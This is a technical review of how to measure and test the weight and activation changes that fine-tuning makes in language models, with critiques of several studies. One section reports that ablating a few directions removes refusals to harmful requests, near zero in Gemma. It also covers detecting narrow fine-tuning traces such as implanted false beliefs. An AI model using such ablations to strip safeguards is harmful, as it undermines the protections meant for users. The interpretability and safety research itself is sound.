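The variance cancels, so the size of the random numbers doesn't matter. For a square matrix the formula gives n/4. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it gives 25% of the maximum rank for the 896 × 896 attention matrices, 49% for the 4,864 × 896 matrices and 53% for the 128 × 896 ones. A stable rank at 25% of the maximum therefore matches the noise value for the 896 × 896 matrices but is about half the noise value for the other two shapes. Altaf compared the formula with the difference between two random initialisations of this model and found agreement to within 0.01 for every shape.

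The same law gives approximate noise values for the other measures, here for a 100 × 100 matrix:

| | Invented spectrum | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 100 | 99 |
| Entropy effective rank | 88 | 80 |
| 90% energy rank | 81 | 51 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 50 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 25 |

The invented matrix is at least as diffuse as noise by the threshold count, the entropy effective rank and the energy rank, but more than twelve times as concentrated as noise by the participation ratio and the stable rank.

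### An instruction-tuning update next to noise

Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples and computed the five measures for each of its 168 attention and MLP matrices. The averages, as fractions of the maximum rank, were:

| | Update | Noise | Distance below noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.976 |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.846 |
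| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.590 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.178 |

The update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, although Altaf at first took the 97% to mean that the update was diffuse, almost like noise. Its strongest direction held 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% in the random matrix. Without that direction, the stable rank was still 0.126, against 0.440 for noise, so a single outlying direction doesn't explain the difference.

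Both descriptions of the update are correct, because it has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that holds most of the energy. The 2% gap in the threshold count depends on an arbitrary cut-off. It widens to 18% when the count includes only singular values above 10% of the largest, instead of 1%. An earlier study that Altaf cites described updates from reinforcement learning and preference tuning as nearly full rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. Its cut-off may differ from Altaf's, but noise reaches 99.6% on a similar count, so such a figure hardly distinguishes an update from random numbers.

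A random matrix is also a weak baseline, because almost anything training produces has some structure. The pretrained weights have a stable rank of 0.178, far below that of noise. On average, the update is more concentrated than the weights, but the two are about equally concentrated in the matrices that project the MLP's output back to the residual stream.

The pattern holds for larger models. Altaf measured thirteen published model pairs with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold count was between 91% and 99% for all of them, while the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. For Qwen3-8B, the stable rank was 0.082, compared with 0.373 for noise.

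### Controls without alignment content

A concentrated update shows that training did something. To attribute the concentration to instruction tuning, researchers need to know what the update would look like after training on something else. Altaf ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, with the same optimizer settings and the same number of training tokens for each kind of data. In the scrambled condition, Altaf shuffled the word order within each Wikipedia article, which keeps the words and removes nearly everything else a model could learn. The stable ranks were:

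| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

On Qwen, fine-tuning on instructions, Wikipedia and code gave almost the same stable rank. On SmolLM2, the differences were larger than the variation between random seeds, but the instruction update fell between the other two. The amount of training mattered more than the presence of instructions. Python files are long, so the code runs took fewer optimizer steps. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, the stable rank rose to 0.114 on Qwen and 0.042 on SmolLM2.

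Fine-tuning on scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated updates. Altaf tested whether these updates mainly shift the output towards common words, but instruction and code updates do this too, so the result remains unexplained.

Updates with the same stable rank can still point in different directions, so Altaf also compared the sixteen strongest output directions of each pair of updates. The overlap is 1 if both sets of directions span the same subspace and about 0.02 to 0.04 for random subspaces. On SmolLM2, updates from two runs on the same kind of data with different seeds overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51, and updates from runs on different kinds of data overlapped by 0.12 to 0.13. The kind of data therefore affects the directions of an update more than the shape of its spectrum.

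For preference training, Altaf ran DPO on the instruction-tuned Qwen model with 10,000 pairs of answers. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the DPO model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. The stable rank was 0.053 with the real labels and 0.055 with the half-swapped ones. The directions of the real DPO update overlapped about as much with the control (0.27) as with a second DPO run (0.28).

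These controls rule out using a low stable rank as a signature of instruction or preference tuning, at least in models of 360 to 500 million parameters trained on about two million tokens per epoch. They are weaker evidence about preference training in general. The DPO test used one model, and its average training loss was 0.69, about ln 2, where DPO starts, so the model had learned the preferences only weakly. The control also shared half its labels with the real run. Stronger preference training on a larger model might leave a signature that this experiment could not detect. Altaf did not train any model with reinforcement learning.

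### Seeds, learning rates and low-rank training

Some updates have a low rank by design. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and learns the update as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, the update's rank can't exceed 32. The product of two random matrices with the same shapes as B and A is therefore a fairer baseline than a full random matrix, whose rank isn't limited in this way.

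In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA on math solutions, using six training objectives. The effective rank of the updates was about 16 for SFT and three of its variants and 24.5 for DPO. They infer from this that DPO writes into a higher-dimensional subspace. They do not give the effective rank of a noise update or say which measure of effective rank they used. By most measures, the product of two random LoRA matrices would have an effective rank close to 32, so DPO's update is closer to noise than SFT's. DPO's update was also 13 times smaller than SFT's, after training with a tenth of the learning rate and about a fortieth as many rows of data. Its higher rank could therefore reflect less training instead of a different objective.

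The comparison of directions has better reference values. The DPO and SFT updates had a cosine of about 0.06, but this doesn't show that the two solutions are unrelated. Two SFT runs that differed only in the random seed had a cosine of just 0.07 at the learning rate used for DPO, and 0.36 at a rate 100 times higher. Averaging the two seeds' updates worked about as well as either one, so the low cosine did not mean that the models had learned different things. LoRA starts from a random matrix A, so the update's input directions depend partly on the seed.

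The seed can't explain the DPO result, because all six objectives used the same seed. A closer reference is SFT with the same seed and a tenfold change in learning rate, which gave a cosine of about 0.55. The DPO value is well below that, so the objective or the smaller dataset probably made a real difference, but the design doesn't separate their effects.

### Checking that two checkpoints are related

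Subtracting two weight matrices gives a plausible-looking update even if neither model descends from the other. Altaf found this with OLMo 2 1B. The published SFT model's weights had a cosine of 0.00 with those of the main published base model across all 112 matrices, so the two did not share a random initialisation. The SFT model's true parent was a checkpoint from the middle of the developers' training process, published as a separate branch, with a cosine of 0.995.

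None of the rank measures would have exposed the mistake. The difference between the unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the real update's 0.080 and far below the 0.336 for noise. Trained models have concentrated weights, and the difference between two of them keeps some of that concentration.

The cosine is cheap to compute and should come before any other measurement. For two matrices of equal length, it also fixes the relative size of the update:

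|ΔW| / |W| = √(2 − 2 cos)

A cosine of 0.995 between the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version corresponds to an update 10% as large as the base weights, and a cosine of 0 corresponds to one 141% as large. All seven pairs of base and instruct models that Altaf measured had cosines of at least 0.99. Models trained much further, such as those specialized for code or math, can have cosines as low as 0.20 with their true parent. An intermediate cosine therefore doesn't settle whether one model was fine-tuned from another, but a cosine of zero shows that it wasn't.

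### Checking what 16-bit rounding erased or added

Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00003 before its stored value changes. Common optimizers move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of one millionth, a typical value for reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.01 has to move in the same direction for about 30 steps before its stored value changes.

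Training software often keeps a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, where small updates accumulate until they cross the rounding threshold. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with such a copy and found that more than 99.4% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. Without the 32-bit copy, the small updates are lost. In Altaf's first round of experiments, which stored the weights only in bf16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, and Altaf discarded those runs. Rounding can also slow learning. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that at low learning rates, bf16 training needed more iterations to reach the same reward than training in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing.

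A researcher who counts changed weights can mistake the effect of bf16 rounding for a property of the training method. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models with their starting points and counted the weights whose bf16 values were identical. The share of unchanged weights was 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT and 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning. An earlier study had concluded from similar figures that reinforcement learning trains only a small part of the network. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity went away.

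Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has a real preference for changing certain weights, beyond the effect of rounding, and that the structure of the pretrained weights steers it away from the entries that dominate each matrix. Part of their evidence is that the changed weights tend to be small. Rounding alone would produce that pattern, because bf16 numbers are more finely spaced at small values. They also scrambled the weights of two layers in a way that preserved the model's function, and found that training then changed different positions. But scrambling also moves the small weights, so rounding could explain this result too. Repeating the count of changed weights on 32-bit copies would show how much of the preference is due to rounding.

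Rounding can also add directions to an update. Each bf16 checkpoint has its own rounding errors, so subtracting one checkpoint from another adds a faint, noise-like matrix to the real change. Altaf simulated these errors for each published pair and used the largest singular value they could produce as a noise floor. By Weyl's inequality, rounding alone can't create a singular value above this floor.

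| Update | Entries exactly zero | Directions above the rounding floor | Threshold count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 2% | 97% | 0.980 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 14% | 78% | 0.969 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 39% | 13% | 0.908 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 52% | 3% | 0.922 |

The two OLMo updates use more than 90% of the available directions by threshold count, but rounding could account for most of those directions. Both updates are less than half a percent of the size of the weights, so storing the weights in bf16 may hide much of what those two training stages did. Counting the entries of an update that are exactly zero takes one line of code and gives an early warning of this problem.

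### Matching singular vectors

The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions, which are given by its singular vectors. To check whether fine-tuning rotated these directions, some researchers compare the first singular vector of the base matrix with the first of the tuned matrix, the second with the second, and so on. This works only if fine-tuning doesn't change the order of the directions.

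Suppose a matrix has five directions with singular values 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6, and tuning raises the fourth to 5.1 without rotating anything. The fourth direction now ranks first, and the three that were ahead of it each move down one place. Comparing the directions before and after tuning by position gives cosine similarities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. A researcher would see a larger top singular value, four new top directions and a preserved fifth, although none of the directions changed.

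Directions with close singular values can also mix. Take a 2 × 2 matrix with 2.00 and 1.98 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let tuning change both zeros to 0.03. Each singular vector turns by 36°, but the two together still span the same plane. Wedin's theorem describes when this happens. If γ is the gap between the k-th singular value and the next, and the strongest direction of the update has size |ΔW|₂ < γ, then the largest angle θ by which the top k directions turn, taken together, satisfies

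sin θ ≤ |ΔW|₂ / (γ − |ΔW|₂)

Zhu and colleagues write the bound without the subtraction, which is a fair approximation only when the update is much smaller than the gap. In the 2 × 2 example the update is 0.03 and the gap is 0.02, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Large matrices normally have closely spaced singular values. In a matrix with 4,096 of them, the average gap is about 0.02% of the largest value, so an update whose largest singular value is 1% of the matrix's largest is about 40 times the average gap.

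#### A report of nearly orthogonal top directions

In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on 170,000 commonsense questions and compared the singular vectors at matching positions in the base and tuned weight matrices. The top vectors were "nearly orthogonal", while the lower ones stayed closely aligned. The top singular values grew and the others hardly changed. Si and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a few dominant directions towards the task and preserves the rest.

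The five-direction example gives the same pattern without any rotation. If fine-tuning strengthens directions that ranked somewhat lower, they move up and displace the ones above them, while the vectors further down keep their places. Si and colleagues do not report the gaps between the top singular values or the size of the update, so a reader can't tell reordering from rotation. They describe the run as full fine-tuning but give training settings only for LoRA and similar methods. They also don't mention taking the absolute value of the cosine, which matters because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary and a cosine of −1 therefore means perfect agreement.

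Mixing between close singular values is a less likely explanation on its own. The largest singular values of a trained matrix are usually well separated, while the lower ones are close together, so mixing should mostly affect the lower singular vectors. But Si and colleagues found those vectors aligned.

Two other studies point against a general rotation of the top directions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared each of the ten strongest tuned vectors with every pretrained vector, so a change in order could not be mistaken for a rotation. In models such as LLaMA2-7B, the vectors still matched nearly one-to-one after full fine-tuning. LoRA often added strong directions that resembled no pretrained vector, which pushed the existing ones down the order. If Si and colleagues used a low-rank method, some of their top directions could therefore be new,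 but the low cosines for the others could still result from the change in order.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, matched singular vectors by position, as Si and colleagues did, but took the absolute values of their similarities. Across language and vision models, the leading vectors stayed aligned and the lower ones less so, the reverse of the pattern in LLaMA3-8B. They also put the pretrained singular vectors back into a fine-tuned BERT model while keeping its new singular values. This barely changed performance, whereas using random vectors instead damaged it.

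The result for the leading vectors is more secure than that for the lower ones. Reordering and mixing can only lower the cosine between vectors at matching positions, so a high cosine is good evidence that a direction survived. A low cosine may mean that the direction rotated, mixed with others or moved to a new position in the order. Any of these could explain the weaker alignment that Yu and colleagues found among the lower vectors.

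#### Comparing subspaces

Searching all the pretrained vectors for a match accounts for reordering but not mixing. A tuned vector that is an equal blend of four pretrained ones has a cosine of only 0.5 with each, although it lies entirely within the space they span. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing whole subspaces. They take the top k vectors of each matrix as the columns of U_base and U_tuned and compute the singular values of U_baseᵀ U_tuned, which are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. If all k cosines are near 1, the subspaces nearly coincide, even if the vectors within them were reordered or mixed.

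When k equals the smaller dimension of the matrix, the top k singular vectors fill the whole space on at least one side, so the overlap is 1 whatever the training did. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, points this out and uses k = 32. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes keeping all singular vectors for its principal angles, which would make every angle zero for a square matrix. The top k vectors are also unstable when the kth and next singular values are close, so it helps to try several values of k and report the gap between those two singular values for each.

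Subspace comparisons also need a size-matched baseline. Zhu and colleagues found smaller principal angles after reinforcement learning than after SFT. But reinforcement learning updates are generally much smaller, and Wedin's bound limits how far a small update can turn a well-separated subspace. Shrinking the SFT update to the same size before comparing would show whether reinforcement learning also avoids the main directions.

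Interpreting the LLaMA3-8B result requires the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by the top 10 or 20 vectors before and after fine-tuning, the singular values around the cutoff, and the same angles after adding a random matrix as large as the real update. If the angles are small, the top directions only changed order. If they are large and the random matrix barely moves the subspace, fine-tuning rotated it.

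## Testing whether a measured change affects behaviour

Probes, lenses, sparse dictionaries and rank measures can show how a model's internals differ after fine-tuning, but not whether the difference affects what the model writes. To test this, researchers have to alter the activations or weights and check whether the output changes.

### Why a large or readable change may do nothing

Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the later layers use only 3 × h₂. Fine-tuning adds 10 to h₁ for half of the test prompts and 1 to h₂ for the other half. A singular value decomposition of the changes ranks h₁ first, with 100 times the energy of h₂, and a probe on h₁ tells the two halves apart perfectly. But the output changes only for the second half, by 3.

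Researchers can remove a direction (ablation), add one (steering), or copy in an activation from another input or another model (activation patching).

Ablating a direction in the tuned model can remove more than fine-tuning added. Suppose an activation's component along that direction is 2 in the base model and 5 in the tuned model. Ablation sets the component to 0, which also removes the 2 that was there before fine-tuning. Patching the base model's 2 into the tuned model removes only the 3 that fine-tuning added.

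### What to compare an intervention with

Almost any damage to a network changes its behaviour, so the effect of intervening on the tested directions should be compared with the effect of intervening on random ones. The random directions should match the tested ones in number and in how much the intervention changes the activation. Matching only the number is a weak control, because three random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space hold on average 0.07% of an activation's energy, while three directions picked for their strength can hold far more.

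The effect of an edit at only one strength is hard to interpret. Researchers should vary the number of directions they remove, or the length of the vector they add, and report the effect at each setting. If they claim that the change is in certain layers, they should also make the same edit in an unrelated range of layers.

Researchers also need to check the model's general ability after the edit, especially when the outcome is a refusal rate, because a model that writes nonsense also has a low refusal rate.

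### Nakamura's ablations

Nakamura used ablation to test the template-matched matrix, the one that compares the two models on identical chat-formatted input. The test removed the matrix's strongest directions from the tuned model's activations and counted refusals on 100 new harmful requests. The control removed the same number of random directions at the same layers. With three directions, the refusal rates were:

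| | No edit | Three strongest removed | Three random removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 54% | 95% |

The directions that the matrix picks out clearly matter more than random ones. How many of them matter differs by family. In Gemma, a single direction was enough to bring refusals close to zero. Qwen's rate fell steadily as Nakamura removed more directions, to 6% at ten. Llama's curve was irregular:

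| Directions removed from Llama | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 85% | 80% | 92% | 66% | 10% | 3% |
| Random | 97% | 94% | 93% | 96% | 87% | 95% |

Nakamura concludes that ranking the directions by singular value does not rank them by causal effect. Removing only Llama's first direction lowered refusals to 84%, while removing only the second left them at 99%, slightly above the unedited model. Removing the third, fourth or fifth alone gave 94%. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval around a rate of 97% runs from about 92% to 99%, so none of directions 2 to 5 has a clear effect on its own, and the data can't rank them. The curve is better evidence for the conclusion, because removing directions 11 to 20 as well as the first ten lowered the rate by another 56 points. That is more than removing the first ten together did, although directions 11 to 20 have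 smaller singular values.

Nakamura did not test whether the edited models could still answer ordinary questions. Nakamura counted refusals using 15 key phrases, so broken text would count as a non-refusal. A language model checked 150 of Llama's answers, but only with zero, three or five directions removed, when most answers were still refusals. Nakamura reports 100% agreement between this judge and the key phrases, yet also describes seven answers that contained a refusal phrase but that the judge classified as compliance.

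Gemma's result needs this check most. The strongest direction is mostly a shift that harmful and harmless prompts share. Removing it may have disabled refusal specifically, or it may have disrupted everything the model learned about chat. Measuring refusal rates and answer quality on harmless questions would help tell these apart. Nakamura also did not ablate the difference-in-differences matrix, so the experiment doesn't test the direction that best matched the refusal direction.

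### Equal ranks, unequal robustness

Nakamura also built a small network to see what the effective rank measures. It has three layers, is 128 units wide, and learns a yes-or-no task from 20 input numbers. A "safety" rule then requires it to answer 0 whenever the first three inputs all exceed 1. Compliance is the share of such inputs that get a 0.

The change that introduces the rule into the network can be concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. Adding a single vector changed one direction, which is an effective rank of 0.008 of the width. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.17, and fine-tuning with a penalty that spreads the change over many directions gave 0.33 to 0.40, depending on the penalty's strength. Effective rank therefore tracks how concentrated the experimenter makes the change.

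Two of these networks had the same effective rank, 0.40 of the width or about 51 directions, and behaved very differently when Nakamura removed the strongest directions of the change:

| | Effective rank | Compliance before | 40 directions removed | 80 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate penalty | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong penalty | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

So rank alone doesn't predict whether a trained behaviour survives an ablation. "Robust" may overstate the result in the first row, though. Removing 80 of the 128 directions raised compliance from 0.86 to 1.00, which is odd for a network that has lost most of its representation. A damaged network that answers 0 to everything would also score 1.00. Nakamura doesn't report main-task accuracy after ablation, so we can't rule out this explanation from the table.

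### Swapping late layers between two models

Zhou used a layer control and a random control to study the convergence gap, the distance between a layer's decoded prediction and the model's final one. Zhou swapped the MLPs, the feed-forward parts of the layers, between base and tuned models over a window of about 40% of the layers, while the models read the same tokens. The table gives the resulting change in the gap over the last fifth of the layers, in nats, averaged over five model families.

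| | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned MLPs placed in the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLPs placed in the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

The late window had the largest effect in both directions. To test whether any late disturbance would do the same, Zhou replaced the real change with a random one of matched size. The real change raised the gap by 0.327 nats and the random one by 0.003.

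The random control accounts for the size of an edit but not its position. The last fifth of the layers lies inside the late window, so a late edit acts directly on the layers where Zhou measures the gap, while the effect of an early edit has to pass through many unedited layers first. The boundary of the late window is also unclear. When Zhou varied the window's width and centre, the effect of swapping in base MLPs stayed stable (−0.625), but the effect of tuned MLPs on the last fifth shrank to +0.070, with an interval that included zero. Swapping in base MLPs just before the late window also changed the gap. Zhou therefore calls the late MLPs the strongest place tested and does not claim that they form a separate module.

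Zhou checked behaviour only in the Gemma family because its effects were the largest. On 94.7% of assistant-style prompts, a blind judge preferred the original tuned model to a version with base MLPs in its late layers. The same swap in early layers left the quality score almost unchanged (4.75 compared with 4.73), while the late swap lowered it to 3.93. Accuracy fell from 0.517 to 0.483 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but rose from 0.850 to 0.925 on reasoning problems, so the late swap damaged the assistant style without a comparable loss of ability.

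### Whether a late change depends on earlier layers

Tuned MLPs had a smaller effect inside the base model (+0.34) than base MLPs had inside the tuned one (−0.51). This may be because tuned late layers need input that only the tuned model's earlier layers produce. Zhou (2026) tests this in *Same Targets, Different Computation* by cutting both networks at the same layer and recombining the halves.

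Let U be the activations that leave the lower half and L the upper half, each from the base or the tuned model. Both models continue the same raw text until they first prefer different tokens. At that point, t⁺ is the tuned model's choice and t⁻ the base model's, and each combination gets a score:

Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

The effect of swapping in the tuned upper half is then

Δ_base = Y(U_base, L_tuned) − Y(U_base, L_base)

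Δ_tuned = Y(U_tuned, L_tuned) − Y(U_tuned, L_base)

and the dependence on earlier layers is the difference:

C = Δ_tuned − Δ_base

C is the same interaction term as in the four-cell design for chat templates. The late change works about equally well on either model's lower half if C is near zero, and better on the tuned model's lower half if C is positive.

OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, has a large late change that hardly depends on its earlier layers. On math prompts, its upper half moved the score by 3.43 logits after the base model's lower half and by 3.28 after its own. The interval for C, −0.15, included zero. Instruction-tuned models from the same base behaved differently. On a common set of 1,400 prompts, with the cut at layer 19 of 32, the values of C were:

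| Model tuned from Llama-3.1-8B | C, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tülu, after SFT | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek's distilled R1 | +1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct model | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tülu, after DPO | +1.73 |
| Tülu, final | +2.20 |

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the upper half of the tuned model's layers added 2.44 logits when it followed the tuned lower half, but only 0.76 when it followed the base model's lower half. About two thirds of the late effect therefore depends on the tuned earlier layers. An experiment inside the tuned model alone would measure the full 2.44 logits, which a reader could easily attribute to a self-contained late mechanism.

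The released models differ in data, method and amount of training, so the table can't show what makes C large. Zhou therefore ran a controlled experiment with two LoRA fine-tunes that learned the same answers in four output formats. One was trained with ordinary instructions requesting each format, and the other with invented code words. Both learned the task almost perfectly, and their updates were about the same size. The code words raised C by 5.56 logits on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B, and C increased in all six pairs of runs.

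The increase in C is more reliable than the sign of C, because two of the three Llama models trained on code words still had a negative C. The main test also used raw text for all the released models, without the chat template that most of them are meant to use.

### Information that the base model holds but does not use

A probe can decode the same information equally well from two models when only one of them uses it. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found an apparent case in Gemma-3-4B. They wrote a sympathetic and a condemning account of each of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, then had the model judge whether the actions were justified. The outcome is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and the shift is the outcome for the sympathetic account minus the outcome for the condemning one.

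| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Shift in the verdict, in logits | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Cosine between framing and verdict directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The last row compares the contrast direction between the two kinds of account with the direction that raises "Yes" over "No" in the output. In the base model, the cosine between these directions stayed within 0.05 of zero at all 34 layers. The paper emphasizes the ratio of 8.4 between the two cosines, but a ratio is unstable when its denominator is near zero, so the two values are more informative.

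Konrad and colleagues then intervened on the tuned model. Replacing the outputs of ten attention heads with their averages over the dataset reduced the verdict shift from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads changed the shift by +0.23 on average over ten draws. They also removed a four-dimensional framing subspace, which excluded the verdict direction, from the middle layers. This reduced the shift by 82%, compared with at most 23% for any of 20 random subspaces.

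These results are good evidence that the tuned model uses the framing. The evidence that the base model doesn't use it is weaker. It consists of the missing verdict shift and the flat cosine, because the main interventions cover only the tuned model. The base model may not treat the question as a request for a yes-or-no verdict, and if so, its "Yes" and "No" logits are a poor measure of its judgment. Showing it a few answered dilemmas first would test whether this is the problem. The high probe accuracy is unsurprising, since the two accounts use different words.

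*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* studied 13 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the moral subspace models causally use is also present in base models. Supervised fine-tuning reshaped this subspace, but later preference training did not. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared the effects of individual attention heads in base and tuned models. In small models, instruction tuning cut the total effect on moral test pairs by up to 48%, but the division of that effect among the heads changed little. In three larger models, the total fell by 14% in one and rose by 13% and 20% in the other two. A researcher who compared only raw effects in a small model could wrongly conclude that tuning had reorganised its moral processing.

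### Accurate location, little control

Researchers may know where a model makes a decision and still be unable to change it there. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied errors in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. A logit lens placed the decision in the last quarter of the layers for 70% to 100% of the errors, across five models and two kinds of math problem. Subtracting a "sign direction" there flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors in Llama-3.3-70B, while random directions and edits at control layers had no effect.

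Across all models and tasks, the edit flipped between 4% and 93% of errors. It flipped almost none in Phi-4, whose decision also came late. About 15 of Phi-4's layers write the sign redundantly, and by a much larger margin. Where the edit worked, it changed which sign the model wrote without making the model more accurate. At the same strength in Llama, it turned correct minus signs into errors and left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged.

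Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct a model that overlooked medical emergencies. On 400 patient messages, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, but the model's answers caught only 65 of 144 hazards (45%). Steering at normal strength corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards and made 5 correct answers wrong, while steering in a random direction corrected 7 and made 7 wrong. At ten times the strength, steering corrected 19 and made 4 wrong, but the team ran out of computing budget before testing a random direction at that strength.

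Basu and colleagues call the difference between the probe's 98% AUC and the model's 45% detection rate a gap between knowledge and action. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because AUC and detection rate are different measures, and a better program for reading the answers raised the detection rate to 73%. Part of the probe's score could also come from recognising who wrote each message. Physicians wrote half of the messages, and 66% of those were hazards, compared with 6% of the real patient messages in the other half. A probe that recognised only which half a message came from would reach an AUC of 0.83.

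The study also clamped 20 hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder, but this changed no outcomes, and neither did clamping random features. An edit with no effect under any condition may be too weak, or may not reach the later layers. Clamping a feature known to change the output, as a positive control, would show whether the method works.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Activation differences sometimes reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single theme such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens.

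The average activation differences contained information about the training topic, even though the texts used to measure them were unrelated to it. When the researchers decoded the differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the topic, depending on the model. Adding the average difference to the tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its training data. An AI agent given these results identified the broad topic for 91% of the models after asking each at most five questions. An agent without the results did so for 39% of the models after asking each up to 50 questions.

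To find out why the trace exists, Minder and colleagues took the average difference between the tuned and base models' activations, and replaced the tuned model's component along that direction with the base model's. This raised the tuned model's prediction error on the fine-tuning data, so the shift helps with that data. On unrelated web text, the replacement lowered the error in a Qwen and a Llama model. This suggests that the models overfit, learning to represent the theme shared by all their training examples even when the text is unrelated to it.

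Broad post-training does not seem to leave comparable traces. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B in the same way and found no clear signal. The one apparent exception came from seven Chinese words at a single token position. They could have missed a readable trace, because they did not have the real training data and judged relevance against a public substitute. Three image-and-text models tuned for fields such as food and biomedicine left weak but partly detectable traces.

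Data diversity seems to be the main factor. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer identified the topic reliably. In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing also weakened the false beliefs that training was meant to instil.

This limits what we can learn about comparison methods from narrowly tuned test models. For example, narrow training may have made the features in *Delta-Crosscoder*'s test models unusually easy to find. A method that succeeds on such models still needs to be tested on ordinary chat tuning.

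### States the model never visits

Editing an activation may produce a value that no real input would, and later layers may respond to it in ways they don't in ordinary use. Zhou lists this among the known ways that patching can mislead, along with interventions that activate dormant pathways.

Patching can change a model's output through a dormant pathway, one that real inputs never activate. Suppose h₁ is +1 for sympathetic accounts and −1 for condemning ones, and the later layers ignore it. Suppose also that h₂ is 0 for every real input, although the later layers would respond if it changed. Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from a sympathetic run, (1, 0), into a condemning run, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The output changes because h₂ is no longer 0, so the diagonal direction appears to have an effect that ordinary inputs never produce. The usual control, patching a random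 direction, would not expose the error, because a random direction in a large space would barely change h₂. Comparing the edited activation with the range that real inputs cover would expose it.

One response is to build interventions from values that a model actually computes. Konrad and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their average because setting them to zero would give the activation an unnatural length. Minder and colleagues rejected random vectors as a baseline because such vectors may point in directions that later layers hardly respond to, which would make any real direction look important. Instead, they used differences between two activations that the base model had computed on chat text. These had more effect than random vectors, though the effect was still close to zero in most cases.

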